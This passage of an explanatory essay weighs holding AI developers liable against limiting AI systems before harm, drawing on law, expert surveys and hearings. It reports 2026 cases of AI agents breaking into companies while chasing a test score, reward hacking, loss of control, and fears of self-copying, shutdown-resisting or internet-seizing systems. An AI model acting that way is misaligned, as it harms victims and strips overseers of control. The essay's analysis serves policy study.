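# AI catastrophe: regulating the machines or holding their makers responsible

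## What is feared, and what "regulating machines" and "taking responsibility" can mean

Governments that want to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI) can act on the people who make AI systems, on the systems themselves, or on both. On the *builder-responsibility view*, the people and companies who design, train and release AI systems must answer for what the systems do, and policy should target those people and companies. On the *system-limits view*, governments must test, restrict or forbid dangerous AI systems before they cause harm, because holding someone responsible afterwards is not enough. Supporters of the two views often agree about the danger but disagree about when the law should intervene and how far to trust the companies until then.

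In the autumn of 2026 the disagreement reached the US Congress. Since July, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other *developers* (the companies that train models) had hacked companies and meddled with government websites. Agents are models connected to tools so they can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. McCabe reported in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that the developers had not known what their models were doing. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, partly, he said, because AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

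Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a hearing on the break-ins on 30 September, was impatient with such warnings. He complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in September that making AI's creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. But when a senator later asked a Treasury nominee who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved money out of a customer's account, she declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

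### What counts as a catastrophe

Loss of control is the most far-reaching of the fears and the one with the thinnest evidence. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The break-ins of 2026 came later. In the best-known one, the target company repelled the agents, according to a speaker at a congressional panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel*. That incident doesn't meet the definition of loss of control, but the earlier reassurance now seems out of date.

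A second fear is that a malicious person will use a model to kill on a large scale, most likely by making a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to assess how much the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hold such a person back.

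Infrastructure failure is the fear that legislators find easiest to picture. Hawley spoke of agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, and Senator Ruben Gallego of agents that hunt for financial risk and set off a run on the banks. Such an event could result from an attack or an accident, and the difference matters when assigning responsibility. When somebody misuses a model, the developer's product harms the victims through that person's wrongdoing, whereas in a loss of control there may be nobody who wanted the harm.

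Courts have learned most of what they know about AI harm from cases smaller than a catastrophe. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reviews four leading US lawsuits, which concern the design of social media, the algorithms that choose what users see, the automated screening of job applicants, and a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide. These cases are grave, but each has identifiable victims or families and a company that can afford to compensate them. A catastrophe might leave no one to compensate and no company able to pay.

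### How a model comes to behave as it does

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. In machine learning, as Hilbert explains, people supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the rules. Today's leading models are neural networks, layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called *weights*. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mistake, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights determine how the finished model behaves. Because nobody wrote that behaviour line by line, nobody can look up the line that produced a bad answer.

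Developers start by choosing an *objective*, the quantity that training will increase or decrease. A poor choice can harm people even if nobody means harm. Hilbert cites a US algorithm for deciding which patients should get extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, which skewed access against Black patients, who were sicker.

A language model is usually trained first to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability, *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), to the token that actually comes next. Training lowers the sum of −log *p* over a vast body of text that the developer has selected. The sum is small when the model rarely assigns a low probability to the actual next token. The formula has no term for truth, law or harm. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a model that plausibly continues all kinds of text,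 including vicious text.

Developers then shape the model further. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training it on narrower material, such as examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, they let the model act and reward success, which may be judged by people or scored automatically. Some years ago the AI company DeepMind gave an agent the pixels of Atari video games and a reward for points, and the agent learned to bore a tunnel, a strategy no engineer had programmed. That surprise was welcome, but the same procedure can reward a model for getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task (*reward hacking*). It can also leave a system pursuing goals or using methods that its developers did not intend (*misalignment*).

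More choices follow a model's release, often made by different people. A *deployer* puts the model to use by writing standing instructions, picking an audience, setting up filters and deciding which tools and permissions the model gets. A *user* then gives it tasks. Permissions matter a great deal because a model that can only produce text does harm only if a person acts on the text, while the same model with passwords and an internet connection can do harm directly. Bengio and colleagues say that agents pose greater risks for this reason, since people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

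Finally, someone has to watch what the system does and correct it. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents now take so many actions so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

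Even official definitions of AI raise a dispute over how much of a system's behaviour is its makers' doing. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the definition that a UN scientific panel published in July 2026 leaves objectives out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that these changes hide the designers' role. He is right that people set the objectives of training, but the older phrase could also mislead. People define how a model is scored, and the model may acquire habits that nobody chose as it learns to score highly. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose odds the company has shaped without choosing any particular throw.

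### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a woman leaves her garden gate unlatched, and her dog runs out and bites a cyclist. Who is responsible? In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four questions that the word "responsible" can raise.

The dog and the woman both caused the bite. Being one cause among several is enough for *causal responsibility*. Under the test that Porter and colleagues borrow from legal theory, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The open gate and the cyclist's choice of street also pass this test, so causation alone settles little.

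Whether the woman is to blame, her *moral responsibility*, depends on more. She is to blame only if she could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen what might happen, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. If a courier opened the gate while she was at work, and the dog had never even growled at anyone, there is little to blame her for. She may still have *liability*, because in some places the law makes owners pay for a bite however careful they were. Porter and colleagues call her duty to keep the gate latched and the dog under control *role-responsibility*. It is forward-looking, since she had the duty before the bite and would have had it even if the dog had bitten no one.

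With AI systems, the four can fall on different people. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Well-documented engineering failures at the company contributed to her death, but only the safety driver, who had been negligent, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues regard this as a warning that the person nearest to an accident can bear sanctions that others upstream deserve as much or more.

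Politicians often switch between these senses of "responsibility". Hawley's principle for AI companies, "if you break it, you pay for it", is about liability. The executives who met President Trump on 29 September signed a document with the words "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes. That sentence states a duty to prevent harm but doesn't specify who pays if the company fails. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

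### Three senses of "regulating machines"

People who call for regulating AI usually mean rules about what checks a system must pass or what it may do. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, producers of high-risk systems must assess them against the Act's requirements before deployment. Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson, call for an off-switch on powerful systems and tests before release, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports.

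Taken literally, the phrase would mean placing legal duties on the AI system itself, so that the system could break the law and be punished. No country does this. Porter and colleagues note that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, and the Declaration's signatories want to keep it that way. Loose wording can still suggest otherwise. For example, MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would bind the agents' developers and operators.

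Some people want to limit the building of such systems. The Declaration would halt the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus and public support for continuing. It would also ban companies from building systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a parallel that three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw with medieval English animal law. The law treated most dogs as safe and regulated dangerous ones through their owners. People hunted down wolves, which they thought dangerous and beyond anyone's control. Unlike wolves, AI systems are made by companies, so a ban on a system is an order to a company. The Declaration's signatories also want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, so they evidently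 see no need to choose between limiting the systems and holding the builders responsible.

### The legal tools

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to test its own network for weaknesses, and the agent strays into a hospital's computers and shuts down the emergency room. The hospital sues the developer.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that this kind of harm fell within the duty's scope. The developer would dispute the breach most strongly. It could argue that it tested the agent as carefully as anyone in the industry knew how, and if the court agreed, the hospital would bear its own loss.

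Under *strict liability* the developer cannot use that defence, because it has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. The hospital still has to prove that the agent caused the damage. The law has long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the September hearing to apply it to AI developers.

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in how the product was made, in its design or in missing warnings. Lawyers often class this as strict liability, which doesn't depend on how careful the maker was. But in design disputes, American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so the maker's care still matters. The rules apply only to products, so a court must first decide whether an AI system is one.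 At least one US decision has treated an entire chatbot as a product, according to Hilbert, but most courts have assessed each feature separately.

These differences are easy to blur in debate. Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, and Hawley said that whoever makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm. But the legislation he outlined would apply to developers who design agents *recklessly*. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, and it is harder to prove than negligence, let alone strict liability. Criminal law also usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which is poorly suited to cases where an agent has done something that no person had in mind.

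*Prior regulation* means rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as required tests, licences, audits or bans. If the law had required a safety test and the developer had skipped it, the developer would have broken the law as soon as it released the agent, even if the agent never caused any harm.

All of these rules bind a person or a company. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at the panel that Keith covered, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Both views therefore govern people rather than machines, and they disagree about what triggers the duty (carelessness, a defect, the harm itself or release alone), when the rule applies, and how much it leaves to the maker's judgment. A developer that faces only a negligence suit chooses its own precautions, and a court may review that choice years later. A required test removes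 part of that choice, and a ban on building removes all of it.

A rule can apply before any harm occurs and still leave companies a good deal of latitude. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a duty that would apply before any harm. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

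## The case for holding the builders responsible

The case for holding builders responsible starts from the fact that people make AI systems, as they make bridges and medicines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had criticised large language models in their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots". They wrote in the reply that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

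### From artefact to duty

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had defended that premise for years. In a 2010 essay with a deliberately provocative title, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn, so robots should carry no legal or moral responsibility. On this view, makers are responsible for an artefact because they could have made it differently or not at all. A company can train a less capable model, give it fewer permissions or leave it unbuilt, whereas nobody can choose the strength of an earthquake.

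Proponents also point out that people chose the system's objective, training text, tools and release date. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues extend the point to the race between AI companies, which they call "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph and likewise concludes that people can govern new technologies because people make them.

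Supporters say that talk of "rogue" machines hides the choices builders make. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* criticises AI companies for calling their programs "autonomous" and then talking about them like parents who regret a teenager's behaviour but disclaim responsibility for it.

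Experiments give this worry some support. In three studies, the social psychologist Joo found that people who saw a human-like mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. It is less clear that companies benefit, because Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that participants who rated each party separately did not blame the company any less. People can apparently blame a machine and still hold its maker responsible, at least when a researcher asks them about the maker.

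Proponents conclude that if people make the choices, duties and penalties should fall on those people. The security expert Bruce Schneier puts this bluntly in *AI and Trust* (2023), where he says governments drafting AI safety laws are making a critical mistake: "They try to regulate the AIs and not the humans ..." He thinks people already mistake companies, which provide services, for friends, and will do the same with AI. He writes that AI systems "don't have agency" because people build, train and control them, so a human is always responsible for what a system does. He allows that this may not be true forever. He repeated the criticism in a new version, published under the same title in June 2025, after the EU had passed its AI Act.

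The charge is unfair to the EU, whose Act places duties on the companies that produce and deploy AI systems. Schneier also wants laws on when AI may affect the world, minimum security standards, and disclosure of how companies train their models. He wants governments to regulate before harm occurs rather than wait to punish someone afterwards, and to be clear about whom the rules bind.

### Three camps

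McCabe describes the people now demanding legal responsibility for AI companies as an "unlikely coalition". Its members disagree about what they are afraid of.

Some critics see the fear of catastrophe as part of the problem. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues wrote that the pause letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored existing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They said such language also exaggerates what the products can do. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people whom AI systems harm, such as gig workers and migrants at automated borders, to have a say in the rules.

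The critics' case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on whether worse ones will follow, but their dismissal of worse harms does, and it has held up poorly. In 2023 a critic could call it science fiction to worry about AI agents breaking into companies on their own initiative, but such break-ins have been documented since the summer of 2026.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They recommend countering misuse through resilience, which means strengthening defences such as email filters and software security, rather than by restricting access to powerful models. They point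 out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. They also fear that restricting models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives this position mixed support. According to the account Keith reports, OpenAI's agents were still in a training run, so the slow spread of AI through the economy protected nobody. But the victim's own defences mattered a great deal. Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

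Porcaro is among those who take the danger seriously and ask who should pay for the harm. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro points out that AI companies describe their own products in much the same way, as increasingly good at breaking into computers and protected only by imperfect guardrails. If they are right, he argues, the law should treat advanced AI like dynamite. Courts would then not need to decide what careful AI research looks like, and companies could not leave the public to bear the cost of their experiments.

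Others in this camp prefer product liability. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would treat the developer of "inherently dangerous AI" as a manufacturer, liable for unsafe design and poor warnings. It places liability on developers because that costs society least. The DT Next editorial adds that liability law already exists and that lawsuits have forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they do business. It concedes that liability is "an incomplete answer".

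This camp has not settled which company should pay. The editorial compares an AI company to the owner of a tiger, who must pay for a bite however well he trained and guarded the animal. But the law on wild animals makes the tiger's keeper liable, and the keeper may not be the breeder. A developer that runs agents on its own computers is both breeder and keeper. If a bank licenses the model and runs it, the comparison suggests that the bank is liable. Porcaro would let a victim recover damages from the company that hosts the model or from the model's user, while the Center for Humane Technology looks first to the developer.

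A third camp compares makers to parents. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in his essay *Love Your Monsters* that Dr Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not creating it. Latour was writing about technology in general, and he concluded that makers should go on caring for what they have made. The computer scientist De Kai applies the comparison to AI in *Raising AI* (2025). He counts the public among the parents, because AI systems learn from how people behave online.

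If everyone is held responsible for AI, a company can share the blame with its customers. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of doing this when he announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT. He presented the old restrictions as a burden on the many users without mental health problems, which, on this reading, moved attention from the company to its users.

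Comparing AI companies to parents makes a good case that their duties should continue after release, but applying the same liability rules would hold companies less responsible than supporters of the comparison may want. Parents in the United States generally don't pay for a child's wrongdoing unless they were careless themselves, apart from limited sums under state laws, and their responsibility ends when the child grows up. A company that sells an AI system for profit has a weaker claim to that leniency, and there is no obvious date on which its duties should end.

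### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert turns the premise these camps share into a method a court could follow. He divides the life of an AI system into five layers and assigns each layer to the people who make the decisions in it.

| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developer | What training will reward | The system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known failings |
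| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, architecture and feedback | The same as at layer 0 |
| 2. Deployment | Provider or deployer | Audience, purpose, standing instructions and safeguards | Fitness for that use, warnings and promises |
| 3. Use | User | Requests, including attempts to get round safeguards | Those requests, and heeding warnings |
| 4. Continuing care | Operators and users | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Failure to act |

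Developers seldom intend a particular harmful sentence, so Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific a person's intention was and by what they knew or should have known. The law already has such a scale, which in criminal cases runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. A company that never chose a particular output can still be reckless or negligent about the risk of a known kind of harm. Clear warnings can shift some of the responsibility to the user.

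At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision and what that person intended by it (*attribution*). It would also ask whether the decision led to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk (*causation*). It would then divide responsibility in proportion to the answers (*apportionment*). Where nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert would apply the existing rule of joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible.

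One of Hilbert's examples is a chatbot that searches the web. A user asks about a school shooting, then looks for a map of a particular high school, then for local gun shops. The chatbot raises no alarm because its designer cut its memory between turns, a decision that belongs to layer 2. A version that remembered the earlier requests might have noticed the pattern, so a reasonable alternative seems to have existed. Hilbert concludes that responsibility shifts from the company that trained the underlying model towards the company that built the chatbot. A user who attacked the school would still be responsible for the attack.

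Hilbert maintains that the chain of human decisions never breaks. Even if one model supplies the rewards that train another, somebody gave the supervising model its task. In the July break-in, as he describes it, the operator switched off safety controls and gave the system the sole aim of scoring well on a security test. The operator is still responsible even though the system discovered that hacking another company would help. The chain would break only if a system replaced its own objective with goals that nobody could trace to a human, which Hilbert says no existing system can do.

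He is probably right about the chain of decisions, but such a chain doesn't establish fault. One also leads back to the owner of a dog that bites someone after never having growled at anyone. A developer's fault depends on whether it could have foreseen that kind of harm, and so on how broadly a court describes the kind. It was foreseeable that an agent under pressure to score well might cheat, but not that these agents would turn a software package manager into a message board and attack Hugging Face. The breadth of the description can determine whether nearly every harm is somebody's fault or hardly any is. Hilbert says courts should choose "the appropriate level of generality", but he gives no rule for finding it.

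The layers may also be less distinct than they appear in the table. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* argues that the development, deployment and use of complex technologies are overlapping cooperative processes, and proposes basing liability on the responsibilities people share where these stages meet. For example, a company might retrain a model on its users' conversations, so that using the model also contributes to its development.

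Hilbert admits four gaps in his proposal. One is that when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, a victim may be unable to prove who contributed what. He would borrow from the American Superfund law on polluted land, which holds each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. He also suggests shared funds like the one that compensates people for vaccine injuries. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

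Proof is hard even against a single company, because the victim cannot inspect the system that contains the evidence. Hilbert would have courts presume a defect whenever an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A third gap arises because product liability depends on whether the defect existed at the time of sale, but others may alter a model or remove its safeguards afterwards. Hilbert wants clearer duties to monitor systems after release, and wants responsibility to move to whoever makes such changes.

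The last gap is that lawsuits take years. Hilbert combines OpenAI's own estimates with usage figures to calculate that around 630,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That number doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their condition, but it shows how many people a product can reach before a court rules on it. Government testing institutes have the expertise to study such products but no power to recall them, while existing regulators can act only within their own sectors. Hilbert proposes an agency, modelled partly on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that could require some high-risk systems to obtain approval before going on sale. He notes that compulsory screening of air passengers, introduced in 1973, cut US hijackings from dozens a year to almost none.

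That proposal is prior regulation. Hilbert set out to show that existing law can trace responsibility through an AI system, but for the gravest risks he also calls for requiring permission before release.

### Whom the public blames and whom experts hold responsible

Hilbert begins with the makers' choices, while Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, begin with the victims' anger. They agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, since responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. But they think it is a mistake to dismiss blaming the machine as mere scapegoating, because what people say when they blame it can help investigators find out what failed.

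Their main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. In 2023 families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They said the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision, which, if true, would make people responsible for the denials.

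Killoran and Park sort complaints into three kinds, each of which leads an investigator back to people. A patient who says "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, and perhaps to the designers who could have explained the system. A doctor who says "I couldn't change what it decided" describes an institution that has given a machine too much authority. Someone who says "it should never allow that to happen" believes the system has crossed a moral line, and the remedy may require new rules as well as technical repairs.

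This opinion article does not test whether sorting complaints this way helps anyone find the cause of a failure. The method also seems better suited to repeated harms than to catastrophes. An insurer with thousands of angry patients can learn from their complaints and change its system, but if an AI system helps somebody release a deadly virus, most of the victims may never have heard of the AI system.

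Experts asked in advance who is responsible for addressing AI risks look to developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, a method in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, they considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, and rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

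The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies just as high for most of them. Members of the public who live with the effects of AI received only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant explained that such people lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risks. Another argued that governments bear even more responsibility than companies because they are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

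Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal part in the harm. A high score is therefore closer to a judgment about who should prevent the harm than to a verdict about blame or damages. The experts also rated each group separately, so a 5 for developers did not lower the score for governments. The study supports the claim that developers should do more than anyone downstream of them, but not the claim that their responsibility could replace regulation.

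On average, the experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Even with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. These figures are averages of personal judgments, and the definition is broad, since a $100 billion loss is a far smaller disaster than a million deaths. Still, they make it harder to argue that catastrophe and current harms compete for attention. Concentrated power and false information, both long-standing complaints of Gebru and her colleagues, were among the five risks the experts considered most severe.

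Saeri and colleagues also conclude that a company that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. The companies that the experts consider most responsible therefore have commercial reasons not to slow down unless somebody makes them, which is a problem for any policy of trusting the builders.

### Licensing the engineers

One version of the builder-responsibility view would also hold individual engineers responsible. Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI systems, would help write the profession's standards and could face malpractice claims for breaching them. They would have duties to third parties as well as to their employers, much as an engineer who designs a bridge has a duty to the people who will drive over it.

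Malpractice law would protect engineers as well as expose them to liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but a doctor accused of malpractice can usually defend herself by showing that she followed her profession's customary practice. Sharma would give AI engineers the same defence if something went wrong even though they had run the required tests. An engineer could also cite her licence and the profession's rules to refuse a manager's order to skip a safety test. Part of the aim is to help engineers resist the dominance of the large technology companies that employ them.

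Customary care protects the public only if the custom is good. Doctors can compare the results of treatments over many patients, but Sharma herself observes that even the engineers who build an AI system cannot say exactly how it makes decisions. A profession in that position might settle on whatever tests its members already run, and the shield would then protect engineers who had followed an inadequate routine. Issues in Science and Technology concludes from earlier technologies that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough". A licence would work better if an outside regulator checked the standards.

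### Must its supporters deny that AI systems act?

Critics object that this argument depends on treating AI as an inert tool, which became harder once agents were breaking into companies without instructions. In the University of Virginia interview *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, the philosopher David Danks raises a related worry about a future in which society fails to solve the problem of accountability and "just keep[s] saying" that a human always has to be accountable.

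The objection weakens Schneier's version. Schneier reasons that AI systems have no agency because people control them, and that people are responsible for what they control. If agents act without their makers' knowledge, the premise about control is in doubt, and responsibility follows less easily. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues rely on the claim that AI has no agency when they say that talk of powerful digital minds misattributes agency to software, but their argument that companies should answer for what their products produce doesn't depend on it.

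Killoran and Park also deny that AI systems have real agency, although they accept that the systems can imitate intentional action through reasoning and planning. Their conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this denial, because they think responsibility also requires moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. An agent that truly intended a break-in but lacked those capacities would still not be responsible, just as toddlers aren't held morally responsible for the plans they make.

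The law professor Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay, by contrast, base their theory on the fact that AI systems act. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they separate an entity's *status* as a legal person from the *attribution* of its conduct to someone else. Courts have long attributed employees' knowledge and intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. Gervais and Nay argue that a court could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a developer, deployer or user. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target," they write. The court would consider how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was deployed.

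Supporters who concede that AI systems act can no longer say that the maker is to blame because it was in control. They must either point to something else the maker did, such as releasing a system it did not understand, or adopt a rule that makes companies pay without any finding of blame. Porcaro takes the second approach, and his comparison with dynamite works whether or not an AI system has a mind.

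The Harvard scholars who compare AI systems to animals also accept that the systems act, and they sort them by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. According to Harvard Magazine, a city's business-advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull. Both have owners who can pay. An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is more like a fox. It has no clear owner, but people tolerate it because it does little damage. If an AI system is like a wolf, dangerous and without an owner, a rule that makes owners pay can't be applied to anyone.

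## The case for limiting the systems before harm occurs

Supporters of limits argue in four steps. First, developers can't reliably predict how the systems they train will behave, or correct them once they misbehave. Second, some of the harms that could follow can't be reversed or compensated for. Third, a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. Fourth, governments should therefore impose limits that bind every developer and take effect before anyone is hurt. Someone who accepts the first two steps can still think that companies will restrain themselves, or that a regulator would do more damage than it prevented.

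### Harms that leave no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the bleakest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that the drives a system acquires in training may lead it to behave differently in new circumstances. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants drink sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system with similarly misdirected drives would take the resources people need to live, and that nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the two argue that they could not learn from this one because it would kill them.

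Some people who build the systems share part of this view. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He added that the field has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue the ends its developers intend).

His chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts this rather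 than arguing for it. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to a similar complaint, because everyone in this dispute is extrapolating from systems much weaker than the ones they disagree about. The break-ins of 2026 show that developers failed to predict what their agents would do, but not that a more capable system would kill everyone.

The case for acting early also applies to irreversible harms short of extinction. Nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading, or delete every copy of a model's weights after thieves have put them online. Small risks of this kind also add up. Suppose each new generation of models carried a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, independent of the others. The chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Developers might learn enough along the way to reduce the risk, but they would also be building stronger systems.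 Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", which for a harm that can happen only once has to mean much smaller than 2% per generation.

Catastrophe can also come before a product reaches any customer, so a test at the point of sale may come too late. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a system could escape its developer's control or be stolen during development. Companies may also use their best models internally for long periods to build the next ones, where regulators can't see them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This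 is one executive's forecast, made in September 2026, and the period it covers has not yet ended.

### What happens to a company that slows down

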